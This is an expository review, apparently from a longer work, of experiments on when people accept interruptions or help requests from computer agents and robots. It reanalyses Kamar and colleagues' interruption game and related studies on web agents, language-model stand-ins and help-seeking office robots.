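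The better evidence is that acceptance changed while the joint benefit stayed the same, so something else must have affected people's decisions. The principal's cost is a plausible candidate, but it fell because the game was nearing its end, and other things changed too. There were fewer moves to think through. The agent had also gone longer without seeing its goal, so the shading that showed its belief had spread over more squares, which may have made the agent seem more lost and more deserving of help. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing requests made in the same round, with the same joint benefit but different costs to the principal. Randomly generated boards probably produced some such pairs, but neither article compares them.

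### Why people might put their own task first

Kamar and colleagues had not expected people to favour their own task in a game where doing so earned them nothing. They suggest that people may distrust computer agents or may be showing the *endowment effect*, a tendency to value something more once it is one's own. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler demonstrated the effect with objects in 1990, and Kamar and colleagues extend it to assigned tasks.

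Distrust of computers cannot explain all of the results. People accepted small gains and small losses more often as the rounds went on, from a "person" as well as from a "computer". If they did so because the principal had less to lose by accepting, then they also gave their own task extra weight when they believed that their partner was human. The endowment effect could explain this, because the principal's goal belongs to the principal whoever the partner is. For the same reason, it cannot explain why people accepted small gains more readily from a "person". Distrust of computers would explain that difference, and both explanations could be true.

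After the experiment, the researchers asked participants how they had decided. One replied, "I always wanted the sure thing for myself." In the 2009 article, the same participant also reported helping an agent that was going the wrong way, but in the 2013 article the two remarks are numbered as if they came from different people. Another participant helped when the agent had little information about where its goal was and enough moves left to catch it, but declined "if it compromised my ability to get my goal".

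The "sure thing" suggests risk aversion, a motive that Kamar and colleagues do not discuss. The principal can see its own goal and will usually reach it if it keeps walking. The agent's gain is less certain even after the principal has helped, because its goal keeps drifting and the agent soon loses track of it again. A certain 3 points and an even chance of 6 points have the same expected value, but a cautious person prefers the certain 3 and will turn down some requests that are worth accepting on average. Caution had little benefit here, though, because pay depended on the total over about thirty games, and good and bad luck would largely have evened out.

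The remark about declining describes a veto, in which a person refuses any request that endangers their own goal, however much the agent stands to gain. If many participants had followed this rule strictly, they would have refused even requests worth 6.0 when the principal's goal was at risk. They refused only about one in twenty requests of that value, so either few people applied the veto strictly, or requests with such a large joint benefit rarely threatened the principal's goal.

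### What the wrong answers cost

For the games with a supposed computer, the share of wrong answers times the benefit at stake gives these average losses, in points per request:

| Joint benefit | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 7 | Average loss | Average share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 24% |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 41% |
| 3.5 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 11% |
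| 6.0 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 6% |

The two largest losses were on early requests worth 1.0 and late requests worth 3.5. They were almost equal, even though the error rates were very different. The third-largest loss, 0.62, was on late harmful requests.

Averaged over the rounds, people lost almost the same number of points at every level of benefit. They made far fewer mistakes when more was at stake, but each mistake lost them more points. Kamar and colleagues write that behaviour agrees with the baseline for large gains. This is true of the answers people gave, but they still lost about as many points on large gains as on small ones.

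People lost an average of 0.46 points per request in round 3, 0.24 in round 5 and 0.46 in round 7. They answered late requests a little more accurately than early ones, with 22% wrong instead of 27%, but their late mistakes lost them more points on average, so their average loss per request was no lower.

Participants who thought they were playing with a computer lost an average of 0.38 points per request, about as much as they would have lost by accepting every request without looking at the board. If a quarter of the requests are harmful, accepting them all loses 1.5 points on each harmful request and nothing on the rest, or 0.375 points per request on average.

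That comparison depends on how many of the requests are harmful. If half had been harmful, participants would have lost 0.75 points per request by always accepting, and about 0.38 by accepting at the same rates as they did in the game. Their judgement would therefore have helped a good deal if the program had asked more carelessly, but a program that asks only when it predicts a joint gain leaves them less to correct.

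Participants who believed they were helping a person lost less, about 0.24 points per request. Their largest average loss was in round 5, on requests worth 6.0 points. They accepted 88% of these requests but lost an average of 0.72 points per request by refusing the rest, more than the 0.66 they lost by accepting 44% of the late harmful requests. The 88% rate is based on about 19 games, so the whole loss comes from roughly two refusals.

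Estimates for the large gains are fragile for this reason. In a group of 45 games, one more refusal of a request worth 6.0 raises the average loss by 0.13 points, and in a group of 19 it raises it by 0.32. A few different answers could easily change the finding that losses were nearly equal at every level of benefit. The broader point, that rare refusals of valuable requests can lose as many points as frequent refusals of minor ones, does not depend on the exact figures.

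### Few people and many games

The experiment's 768 games came from only 26 people. Answers from the same person are not independent, because someone who dislikes being interrupted will tend to refuse repeatedly. There were 24 combinations of benefit, round and supposed partner, and each person played about thirty games, so if everyone met both kinds of partner, a single rate in the table would mostly reflect answers from different people. But a comparison that pools many rates includes many answers from each person, so it gives less information than the number of games implies.

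Kamar and colleagues tested their results with the *sign test*. It takes pairs of observations that differ in one respect, such as the round, and counts how often the first is higher and how often the second is. If the difference has no effect, the two counts should be about equal, and the test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. The test requires few assumptions about the data, but the pairs must be independent.

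According to the 2013 article, the researchers considered "all matched pairs" of data points that differed only in the factor under study. If the data points were the acceptance rates in the table, comparing a benefit of −1.5 with one of 1.0 would involve only six pairs, which could not yield a probability below about 0.03. The reported probability is below e^(−20), or about two in a billion, so the pairs must have consisted of individual games. Two groups of 45 games form 2,025 possible pairs but contain only 90 answers. If the researchers used every possible pair, they counted each answer many times, and the probabilities they report are much too small. If they used each game in only one pair, this problem does not arise, but they do not specify in their articles which procedure they followed.

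The largest differences do not depend on this test. For early requests worth 1.0, the gap between a "computer" and a "person" was 45 percentage points. If the games are treated as independent, the groups of 45 and 19 games give a standard 95% confidence interval of about 21 to 69 points. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but the data are hard to reconcile with no effect unless the two groups of games came from different people. Smaller differences are less certain. For example, the largest loss for a "computer" comes from the drop from 97% to 79% for requests worth 3.5 between rounds 5 and 7, but Kamar and colleagues report no effect of timing on large gains.

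In 2009 the researchers described their results as a first step. They called for further study of why people's answers depended on their own costs, and planned to study trust and whether people overestimate the cost of being interrupted. The 2013 article analyses the same games in more depth, with no new participants.

### A later experiment with a simulated nurse

No replication of the experiment appears to have been published. The nearest later work is *Testing a Computational Model of Interruptions* (Knight, Palada and colleagues, 2025), in which 312 people played a nurse in a simulated intensive care unit. Participants checked vital signs, prepared medication and completed documents to discharge two patients before a deadline. A second nurse, played by a program, also had two patients and sometimes interrupted to ask for help with a task such as checking a dosage. Participants who accepted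 put their own work aside and answered questions about the other nurse's patient. If a participant refused, the other nurse could not continue with that task and either switched patients or asked again.

Participants accepted 72% of these interruptions. To explain their answers, Knight and colleagues used a form of logit choice:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[γ + δ(b − c)])).

Here b is the time pressure on the nurse who asks and c the time pressure on the participant. Each is the time needed to finish the remaining work divided by the time left before the deadline. The parameter γ measures a general readiness to accept, and δ measures how strongly people respond to the difference in time pressure. Knight and colleagues estimated both parameters for each participant and for the group as a whole, which accounts for repeated answers from the same person.

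The model fitted the answers better than an alternative in which the effect of time pressure could rise and then fall. People accepted more often as the other nurse's time pressure grew relative to their own, so in this setting too they weighed the asker's need against the setback to themselves. Some results also resemble those from the late rounds of the interruption game. Participants who were far along in their own work were very likely to accept, however far along the other nurse was. Those who had made little progress accepted more often when little time was left. Knight and colleagues suggest that these participants may have realised they would miss the deadline anyway, in which case stopping to help made little difference to them.

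This makes the own-cost explanation more plausible but doesn't test it. The equation applies the same δ to both nurses' time pressure, and so assumes that people give the two equal weight. Knight and colleagues also did not vary what participants believed about their partner, so the experiment has no bearing on whether people respond differently to a "computer" than to a "person".

The 72% acceptance rate is hard to interpret. The request appeared on top of the participant's current question, and Knight and colleagues point out that people may have accepted more readily because they already felt interrupted. Participants could also carry on after the deadline, as they did in every block of the experiment with the shortest deadline, which probably weakened the sense of time pressure. The interruption game assigns points to each answer, but the simulated ward has no joint score from which to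 calculate the better one. Some acceptances and some refusals may have been mistakes, but the experiment provides no baseline for counting them.

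## Explaining and predicting the deviations

People could refuse requests worth accepting because they choose imprecisely or because they prefer their own task. These explanations predict different acceptance rates, so the published figures can help tell them apart.

### What noise could explain

Logit choice, in which acceptance rises smoothly with the benefit, has a single parameter λ, and one acceptance rate is enough to fix it. In round 3, people accepted 16% of the requests worth −1.5 that seemed to come from a computer. That gives

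λ = ln(0.84 / 0.16) / 1.5 ≈ 1.11.

With this value, the model predicts that people will accept 1 / (1 + e^(−1.11)) ≈ 75% of requests worth 1.0. They accepted 27%.

Other kinds of symmetric noise also can't push acceptance of a beneficial request below 50%. Suppose a person is as likely to overestimate the benefit by any given amount as to underestimate it by that amount, and accepts when the estimate is positive. To refuse a request worth 1.0, the person has to underestimate it by at least 1.0, which can't happen more than half of the time.

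The acceptance rate for requests worth 1.0 also has an upper limit. In round 7, people accepted 41% of the requests worth −1.5 from a "computer", so they must have overestimated the value by more than 1.5 points 41% of the time. If their errors were symmetric, they underestimated by more than 1.5 points equally often, and would have refused a request worth 1.0 each time. They could therefore have accepted at most 59% of such requests.

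| Partner described as | Round | Accepted at −1.5 | Logit prediction at 1.0 | Possible at 1.0 with any symmetric noise | Accepted at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 16% | 75% | 50–84% | 27% |
| Computer | 5 | 16% | 75% | 50–84% | 70% |
| Computer | 7 | 41% | 56% | 50–59% | 81% |
| Person | 3 | 0% | 100% | 50–100% | 72% |
| Person | 5 | 11% | 80% | 50–89% | 94% |
| Person | 7 | 44% | 54% | 50–56% | 100% |

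Noise alone could explain round 5, where the answers to a "computer" are close to the logit prediction and those to a "person" are only slightly above the limit. It cannot explain round 3, when people accepted too few small gains from a "computer", or round 7, when they accepted too many from either partner. The shortfall in round 3 is unlikely to be luck. If the 27% stands for 12 acceptances in 45 independent games, someone deciding by coin toss would accept 12 or fewer in only about one of every 800 sets of 45 games.

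Inattention alone does not explain the low acceptance of early requests, although people who don't examine a request may simply keep playing. To reduce acceptance from 75% to 27%, they would have had to ignore 64% of the early requests. They could then have accepted at most 36% of the large gains in the same round, but they accepted 91%.

### Extra weight on one's own task

Discounting the agent's gain is equivalent to giving the principal's own gains and losses a weight above 1. If that weight is 1.5, for example, the principal refuses a request that loses them 3 points and gains the agent 4 (4 − 1.5 × 3 = −0.5) but accepts one that loses them 1 point and gains the agent 2 (2 − 1.5 × 1 = +0.5), although both requests are worth +1 to the pair.

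In general, with k as the weight on the principal's part, B as the joint benefit and C as the principal's cost, the weighted value is

B − (k − 1)C.

With k = 1.5, the principal refuses whenever C is more than twice B. The principal therefore refuses a request worth 1.0 when C is above 2 points, one worth 3.5 when C is above 7, and one worth 6.0 when C is above 12. Values of C above 7 must have been rare, because a missed goal loses 10 points and pausing for one round does not always mean missing a goal. The same value of k can therefore explain why people accepted nearly all the requests with large gains but refused many with small gains early in the game, when pausing lost them more points.

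People accepted some harmful requests, so noise is still necessary. Putting the weighted value into the logit formula shifts the curve to the right by (k − 1)C. If the shift is the same for all four benefits, the curve best fits the round 3 answers for a "computer" when the shift is about 1.6 points. With k = 1.5, that means an average cost of about 3.2 points. The fitted curve gives acceptance rates of 11%, 40%, 78% and 95%, compared with actual rates of 16%, 27%, 91% and 91%. This is much closer than noise alone, but people changed from mostly refusing to mostly accepting more abruptly than the curve predicts. A proper test would use the principal's cost on each board, which Kamar and colleagues did not publish.

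The extra weight cannot explain the late answers, because it only makes people more reluctant to accept. The upper limits in the table therefore still apply, and in round 7 people accepted far more small gains than those limits allow. They leaned towards accepting, perhaps because the agent looked more lost by then. If the published equations give the wrong benefit, some late requests counted as losses may also have been worth accepting.

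A weight that is the same for every partner also cannot explain why it mattered who people thought their partner was. A lower weight for human partners would fit the higher acceptance of small gains, but not the early refusals of harmful requests from a "person".

Finally, people refused 9% of the early requests worth 6.0 from a "computer". Logit noise with λ = 1.11 predicts about one refusal in 800. Even at a cost of 5 points, a person would need a weight above 2.2 to refuse such a request on purpose. A few participants may have had weights that high, or people may occasionally have made careless mistakes unrelated to the benefit.

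### Forecasting individual answers

An average weight is of little help in predicting what a particular person will do on a particular board. In their 2013 article, Kamar and colleagues trained programs called classifiers to predict each answer from eight features of the game. Five describe the situation: the supposed partner, the round, the principal's distance from its goal, the agent's distance from its goal, and the distance the agent would expect given its belief. The other three are the joint benefit, the principal's part of it, and the agent's part.

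They used two standard methods, chosen because they work with little data. *Naive Bayes* estimates how often each feature value occurs among accepted and among refused requests, multiplies these frequencies, and predicts the more probable answer. Multiplying them assumes that the features are independent once the answer is known, which cannot be exactly true here because the joint benefit is the sum of its two parts. A *perceptron* gives each feature a weight and predicts acceptance if the weighted total is high enough.

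A general classifier learned from many participants and a personal one from a single participant. To test them on answers they had not seen, the researchers used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. The classifiers predicted the following shares of answers correctly:

| Classifier | Five situation features | All eight features | The two individual benefits |
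|---|---|---|---|
| General naive Bayes | 80% | 85% | not reported |
| General perceptron | 81% | 84% | 82% |
| Personal naive Bayes | 75% | 77% | not reported |
| Personal perceptron | 75% | 77% | 84% |

Always predicting the more common answer was right 71% of the time. The ABI rule, which predicts acceptance whenever the joint benefit is positive, was right 82% of the time without any training. Over 768 games, the ABI rule was wrong about 138 times and the general naive Bayes classifier about 115 times.

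The ABI rule with one exception would also reach 85% if the games were spread evenly over the conditions. The exception is to predict refusal when a "computer" makes a round 3 request worth 1.0. It was chosen with hindsight, but no prediction based only on the benefit, the round and the supposed partner could do better, because most people gave the baseline answer in every other condition. A more accurate classifier has to use the positions on the board or something about the individual player.

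Personal classifiers should be good at the latter, and Kamar and colleagues expected them to outperform the others if they had enough data. The data averaged 27 games per person. If people refused about 29% of requests, a personal classifier had only about eight refusals to learn from and up to eight features to relate them to. With so few examples, chance patterns look like habits. For example, someone who happened to refuse twice when the agent was four squares from its goal may seem to refuse at that distance as a rule.

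Accuracy rose from 77% to 84% when the personal perceptron used only the principal's benefit and the agent's benefit. With these two features, the classifier learns little more than how much a person cares about each side. The general perceptron, which applies a single weighting to everybody, was right 82% of the time with the same features, no better than the ABI rule. This supports the idea that people differ in the weight they give their own task. However, the difference seems to matter for only a minority, because the best personal classifier beat the ABI rule for 27% of participants, or about seven people. The best general classifier beat it for 42%.

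Since different classifiers suited different people, the researchers combined the two in a mixture model. For each game, the model used whichever classifier had performed better on the rest of the data. It was 88% accurate, making about 92 wrong predictions, a third fewer than the ABI rule. The researchers tested it by leaving out one game at a time instead of a tenth of the data, so it had slightly more training data than the other models. It also needs a person's earlier answers, which a program does not have for a new user.

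### Using a forecast to decide whether to ask

Multiplying a request's benefit by its chance of acceptance gives the average gain from sending it. At the acceptance rates for a "computer", a request worth 1.0 gains the pair an average of 0.27 points in round 3, 0.70 in round 5 and 0.81 in round 7. A request worth 3.5 gains 3.2, 3.4 and 2.8 in the same rounds. An agent that can ask only once should therefore delay a small early request if it expects to have one of similar value later, but it has little reason to delay a valuable one.

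In this game, unlike in an office, the agent lost nothing when a request was refused. It also had no later chance to save the request for, so it should send any request with a positive average gain, no matter how likely a refusal is.

The agent also has a problem that the classifiers did not. It doesn't know where its goal is, so it cannot calculate the actual benefit, the agent's share of it, or its own distance from the goal, all of which the best general classifiers used. It has to make a forecast for each possible location and average the results:

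average gain from asking = Σ b(g) × p(g) × B(g),

where b(g) is the agent's belief that the goal is at g, B(g) is the joint benefit if it is there, and p(g) is the chance that the person then accepts.

This average can be higher than the gain from a request the person is certain to accept. Suppose the agent thinks an answer is equally likely to be worth 3.5 or −1.5 points to the pair. If the person always accepted, asking would gain an average of 1.0 points. At the round 5 rates for a "computer", the person accepts 97% of the good requests and 16% of the bad ones, so asking gains an average of 0.5 × 0.97 × 3.5 − 0.5 × 0.16 × 1.5 ≈ 1.58 points. This is higher because the person can see the board and rejects most of the bad requests. If the chance of the good outcome were only 20%, automatic acceptance would lose an average of 0.5 points, but asking a person with the same acceptance rates would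 still gain 0.49.

An agent that followed this reasoning would send more bad requests, and people might not keep answering as they had before. For this reason, Azaria warns against planning around a fixed model of human behaviour in *Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented* (2022). His example is a self-driving car that stops on a highway whenever it predicts that someone wants to cross, which may tempt people to cross highways. He suggests updating the model after the agent has changed its behaviour, or having the agent maximise a weighted sum of its own payoff and the person's. The interruption game already weights the two payoffs equally, so updating the model is more relevant there.

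Kamar and colleagues propose something similar for the writing assistant. A designer would have the assistant make requests according to the rational model, record how a representative group of users responded, and train a classifier on those responses, using features such as the length of the text. Kamar and colleagues did not test an agent that used the forecasts, so the experiment does not show how many points an agent would gain if accuracy rose from 82% to 88%.

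### Predicting when users of web agents step in

Web agents, which click and type on websites for their users, need such forecasts in a less controlled setting. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) presents CowCorpus, a dataset from 20 people who each completed 20 tasks with an agent based on the language model GPT-4o. Ten of each person's tasks were standard, such as finding a flight within a budget, and the person chose the other ten. The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and the user could let it continue, pause it or take over. The dataset contains over 4,200 actions by the users and the agent.

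Users stepped in to correct mistakes, to get the agent out of a loop, or to handle things it was bad at, such as drop-down menus. Some stopped it in advance because they feared an error they couldn't undo. Others realized only while watching that they hadn't specified something, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy. In the interruption game, the principal knows the answer before the agent asks, whereas these users sometimes worked out what they wanted because they saw that the agent was about to do something else.

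Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by how often, how much and how late they stepped in, and whether they handed control back. "Hands-off" users rarely intervened, "hands-on" users intervened often, "collaborative" users made brief corrections and returned control, and "takeover" users tended to finish the task themselves. The study is weak evidence that there are exactly four types, because the researcher chooses how many groups the sorting method produces and there were only 20 participants.

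The researchers then trained language models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene. The improvements of 61.4 to 63.4% they report are percentage-point gains in accuracy. The larger model, Gemma 27B, went from 23.9% to 85.3%. It scored low before training because it predicted an intervention at most steps, while users intervened in only 37 of the 251 test steps. A program that never predicted an intervention would therefore also score 85.3%.

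Gemma's precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of interventions it caught) are more informative than its accuracy. After training, its precision was 50% and its recall was 22%. It raised 16 alarms, 8 of them correct, and missed 29 interventions. Claude 4 Sonnet, without special training, caught 12 interventions but raised 67 alarms. The trained Gemma scored only slightly higher for good timing, at 0.303 against 0.293 on a scale from 0 to 1.

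Which model is more useful depends on how much a question burdens the user's attention. If an alarm is right half of the time, asking is worthwhile when the benefit of a useful question is more than twice the burden of asking. For Claude's alarms, which were right 18% of the time, the benefit has to be more than five and a half times the burden. CowCorpus doesn't include the payoffs needed to calculate either amount. It records when people intervened but not when they should have, so a model trained on it will learn to stay silent about mistakes that users tend to miss.

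Guo and colleagues also had too little data, a problem that had limited the personal classifiers in 2013. They trained a separate model for each group except the hands-off users, who had no interventions to predict. Each model did best on its own group except the one for takeover users, which had only 11 interventions to learn from. The model for hands-on users, which had 37, predicted the takeover group better. Pooling similar people is a sensible compromise between one model for everybody and one for each person, but a program still has to find out which group a new user belongs to.

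Unlike Kamar and colleagues, they used their forecasts to build an agent that asked for the user's input only when it predicted an intervention. Sixteen people tried it, four of them from the original study, and rated it on average 36.8% higher than the original participants had rated the earlier agent. But the new agent also interrupted less, which users may have liked regardless of when it asked. Comparing it with an agent that asked equally often at random moments would separate the two effects.

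### Language models as stand-ins for participants

All of these forecasts are limited because they draw on data from few people. Language models could in principle supply any number of answers. *Silicon samples* are sets of model responses that researchers use in place of human ones. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) says they are appealing because human data is expensive, many studies have small samples, and published results often fail to replicate. Nobody has run the interruption game with people while varying the principal's cost and holding the joint benefit constant. A researcher could have a model play that version thousands of times, but the results would help only if the model answered as people do.

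*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, PNAS, 2026) compares fourteen language models with people in a different game. The player chooses among several baskets of hidden prizes and can look at one item at a time, losing a few points for each look. The score is the value of the chosen basket minus the points lost. A *nudge* is a change in how the choice is presented, such as marking one basket as the default. The researchers used human choices from an experiment published in 2023 as the standard for how strongly a player should respond to each nudge.

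People chose the default basket 88% of the time when the game presented it as the default, and 51% of the time when it didn't. Most models came close to 51% without a default, but GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and two other models chose the default every time the game offered one. A study that used these four models instead of people would have estimated the effect of the default at almost 50 percentage points instead of 37, and researchers could not have predicted this error from the models' realistic choices without a default.

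The error can also change direction with timing. People accepted a randomly suggested basket 35% of the time when the suggestion came before their first choice and 25% when it came afterwards. o3 Mini accepted early suggestions more often than people did, but only 7% of late ones. In the interruption game, the timing of a request and the partner's supposed identity were among the factors that moved people away from the baseline, so a stand-in that exaggerates such effects would misestimate what the researcher wants to measure.

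Similar scores also don't guarantee similar behaviour. Without a default, GPT-4o earned 163 points per game and people earned 161. With a default, nearly all the models earned 175 to 179 points and people earned 175, although several of the models accepted the default every time. The default was usually a good basket, so accepting it blindly scored well. A model standing in for people therefore has to match their acceptance rates in each condition as well as their total score.

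Showing the models examples of human play did not remove their excessive sensitivity. More reasoning helped some of them, and with their standard settings GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people in how they responded to defaults, suggestions or highlighted information. But GPT-5 accepted 99% of defaults with minimal reasoning, and fewer than people did with medium reasoning. In the trials with a default, low reasoning effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, and medium effort over 100 times as much. A researcher would need human data to know which setting to use, and the right setting for one nudge may be wrong for another. The newest of the fourteen models date from 2025, so later ones may behave differently.

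Human choices are the right standard for a model that stands in for people, but they are not always good choices. According to *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), an earlier version of the study, participants earned one cent for every 30 points. The best strategy scores about 34 points more per game than choosing at random, so careful play earned roughly one extra cent per game. People might respond to a default differently if more money were at stake. For a model that makes decisions on someone's behalf, the payoff is a better standard, and declining a bad default more often than people do would be an improvement.

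*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that people and language models also differ in standard games of strategy, and that the differences persist across model generations and prompting methods. It suggests treating human decisions as a rational baseline plus a correction, much as Kamar and colleagues did when they trained classifiers on the benefits from their rational model. In the interruption game, however, the correction varies widely. For a request worth 1.0 from a "computer", it is −73 percentage points in round 3 and −19 in round 7, and for an early request from a "person" it is −28. A program can calculate the baseline from the game's rules, but so far researchers have obtained the corrections only from experiments with people.

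## Robots that ask for help and AI systems that offer it

A robot that delivers office mail may get lost and need someone to show it the way. As with the agent in the interruption game, the robot gains from the help and the person who gives it loses time. But office workers don't usually earn points for a robot's deliveries, so it is harder to say when they should help.

In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) studied a robot's requests for help in a virtual office with 31 rooms. Each participant controlled an IT administrator who walked from room to room maintaining computers. Most tasks had a time limit, and participants who started late lost points. Between tasks they had breaks with no time limit. A mail robot, which the instructions described as new to the building, sometimes asked the participant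 to lead it to a room. The participant could lead it there, click "Can't Help" or ignore it.

The researchers varied how busy people were and how often the robot asked for help. They defined busyness, b, as the minimum time needed to reach the next task divided by the time available. It was 0 in breaks, 1/7 at the medium level and 1/3 at the high level. They say the medium level left people barely enough time to help the robot and still do the task, and the high level barely enough for the task alone. By the formula, even the high level leaves three times the minimum, so they were presumably allowing for people who don't take the shortest route. The frequency of asking, ρ, is the share of the last five encounters in which the robot asked for help. Every participant experienced all three levels of busyness but only one of five frequencies, which ranged from 0.2 to 1.0.

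The data cover 140 people and 1,260 requests. Participants led the robot to the right room in 29.3% of cases, ignored it in 45.3% and declined by clicking the button in 21.3%. In the other 4.1% they made some mistake, such as agreeing to help and immediately stopping. Since people may not have noticed some of the requests they ignored, the share they deliberately refused could be between 21% and 67%.

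### Busyness, repeated asking and the person

Nanavati and colleagues fitted a formula that resembles logit choice but has no payoff in it:

P(help) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[h + c₁ + c₂b + c₃bρ])).

Here h is a person's *latent helpfulness*, a fixed trait that nobody can observe directly. It follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 5.89. The fitted values of the other parameters are c₁ = −0.05, c₂ = −5.90 and c₃ = −8.60. They give the following chances of help for an average person and for people one standard deviation below and above the average:

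| Busyness | Frequency of asking | Less helpful person | Average person | More helpful person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break | any | 8% | 49% | 92% |
| Medium | 0.2 | 3% | 24% | 78% |
| Medium | 1.0 | 1% | 11% | 58% |
| High | 0.2 | 1% | 7% | 46% |
| High | 1.0 | under 1% | 1% | 8% |

Whether people helped depended heavily on both how busy they were and how helpful they were in general. A person who is more helpful than average, but very busy and rarely asked, is about as likely to help as an average person on a break.

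Neither helping nor refusing counts as an error in this experiment, because it didn't specify what the robot's delivery was worth to the participant. Participants lost points for starting late but earned none for helping, and everyone received a flat $5. Someone who cared only about points would refuse whenever helping risked a late start, and would have no reason to choose either way during a break. The average participant still helped in about half of the breaks, so people had other reasons for helping. One participant felt sorry for the robot because "We've all been the new girl once." Another thought the robot should be smart enough to know the layout already.

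Frequent requests reduced helping when people were busy, which is puzzling because the time limit for a task was the same however late the person had finished the previous one, so helping earlier did not leave anyone with less time later. If people refused because frequent requests irritated them, they should also have refused more during breaks, but frequency had no significant effect then. People may have learned that a robot that asked constantly would ask again at the next break, when helping would not take time from a task. Refusing while busy would then be a sensible way to postpone help. Nanavati and colleagues did not test this, and they note that the observed rates of helping did not fall steadily with frequency, as the formula assumes they do.

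The formula correctly predicted 78% of the answers given by people whose data had not been used to fit it. Accuracy fell to 70% without individual helpfulness and to 71% without busyness and frequency. Always predicting refusal was right 69% of the time. The full formula requires estimating only one number for each new person, far less than the personal classifiers in the interruption game had to learn from their eight features.

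### How the robot decides whether to ask

Planning such requests is an older problem. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (2021, originally from 2012), Rosenthal and Veloso surveyed potential helpers about how far they would travel, how interruptible they were and how often they would help. Their planner used the answers to weigh waiting for help against disturbing someone in an office. Nanavati and colleagues later developed a robot that learns, while it works, how helpful each person is.

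They used a *Bayes-adaptive* Markov decision process, in which the planner learns about an unknown quantity, here h, as it acts. The robot starts with the bell curve as its belief about h and updates that belief after every answer. At each encounter it chooses between asking and walking past. If it gets no help, it picks one of the 31 rooms at random. Reaching the right room adds 1 point and asking subtracts 0.2.

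For a single encounter the calculation is short. With p as the chance of help, asking raises the chance of reaching the right room by p × 30/31, so it pays if

p × 30/31 > 0.2,

or when p is above about 21%. Over several encounters, asking has a further benefit because the answer tells the robot something about the person.

Suppose a new person is equally likely to be any of the three types in the table. The robot's initial estimate of the chance of help during a break is then 49%. If the person refuses during a break, the less helpful type becomes more likely, and by Bayes' rule the estimate for the next break falls to 26%. After a second refusal it falls to 18%, which is too low for the immediate gain to justify asking. If the person helps the first time, the estimate rises to 73%.

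A refusal from a very busy person is much weaker evidence that they won't help later, because most people refuse when they are very busy. If the robot rarely asks, such a refusal lowers the expected chance of help at the next break only from 49% to 42%. A robot that ignores busyness would treat this refusal the same as one from a less busy person, and would stop asking some people who would have helped later.

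The actual robot learned more slowly than the one in this example. Its formula mispredicted 22% of answers, so the researchers made each update allow for behaviour the formula couldn't explain. This kept one odd refusal from changing the robot's belief too much. To plan ahead, it simulated many possible futures, each with a value of h drawn from its current belief, and used them to estimate which action would score best.

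In a second experiment, 100 people each worked with two robots. One used the full formula, and the other ignored either the person's helpfulness or the situation. Each robot met the participant 20 times. The averages per participant were:

| | Full formula | Ignores individual helpfulness | Ignores busyness and frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 7.76 | 9.64 | 10.40 |
| Times helped | 3.83 | 3.26 | 3.48 |
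| Times refused or ignored | 3.93 | 6.38 | 6.92 |
| Correct rooms | 4.29 | 3.80 | 3.88 |
| Robot's score | 2.74 | 1.87 | 1.80 |

People helped with 49% of the requests from the robot that used the full formula and with about a third of the requests from the other robots. Its score was about 1.5 times as high as theirs. Much of that advantage came from asking less, and the differences in the number of correct rooms were not statistically significant. The score therefore depends heavily on the penalty of 0.2 points per question. The researchers chose this penalty after simulations in which the robots, whichever formula they used, always asked when there was no penalty and never asked when the penalty was a full point.

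The 0.2 points the robot loses for asking also don't reflect how much the person loses by helping. The robot loses the same amount whether the person is on a break or about to miss a deadline, and its score doesn't include the points the person loses by starting late. The robot avoids busy people because they tend to refuse. If a very helpful person is willing to be late, the robot can score well by continuing to ask them. Nanavati and colleagues recognise the related problem that a robot that seeks out helpful people could place an unequal burden on women, whom others often expect to be more helpful. They suggest a penalty for asking the same person repeatedly.

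Acceptance can be much higher when people have no competing task. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024), a robot made nine requests to each of 24 participants, who refused very few of the 216. Two participants declined to push the stuck robot because of the effort, and in other cases people didn't help because they hadn't fully understood the request. In a field study on the street, *Peek into the `White-Box'* (2025), nine passers-by did not realise that a robot needed help, and two of them took its waving flag for a greeting. Another nine understood that it was in difficulty and chose to walk on.

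### What a question costs the person

A robot can weigh the benefit of a question against the disruption it causes only if it has an estimate of that disruption. Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, tried to measure it with a physical robot that fetched pens. Each participant memorised ten words, walked to one of four stations and wrote down the words there. Each station required a pen of a different colour. On the way, the robot asked where the participant was going, and the researchers measured the disruption by how many words the participant remembered.

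The 30 participants, all aged 18 to 22, each completed a control trial without a question, then 15 trials with one. The robot asked its question from 1.2, 3, 4.2 or 5 metres away, either at the start of the walk or in the middle. It asked whether the participant was going to a particular station, whether the station's sign had a particular shape on it, or which station they were going to.

Participants remembered about 7.5 of the ten words whether or not the robot asked them a question. Mannem and colleagues compared nine conditions with the control on three measures of memory, which made 27 comparisons. The only significant difference was that a slightly smaller share of the words participants wrote down was correct when the robot asked from 5 metres away. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce one or two significant differences in 27 comparisons, so this is hardly evidence that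 the question impaired memory.

The published figure for accuracy, one of the three measures, also doesn't match the researchers' definition. They define accuracy as the number of correctly remembered words divided by the number of words on the original list plus any wrong words the participant added. In the control trial, participants remembered 75% of the list and 98% of the words they wrote down were correct, so accuracy must be at least 73%, but the published figure is 52%. The other two measures are consistent with each other and show the same lack of effect.

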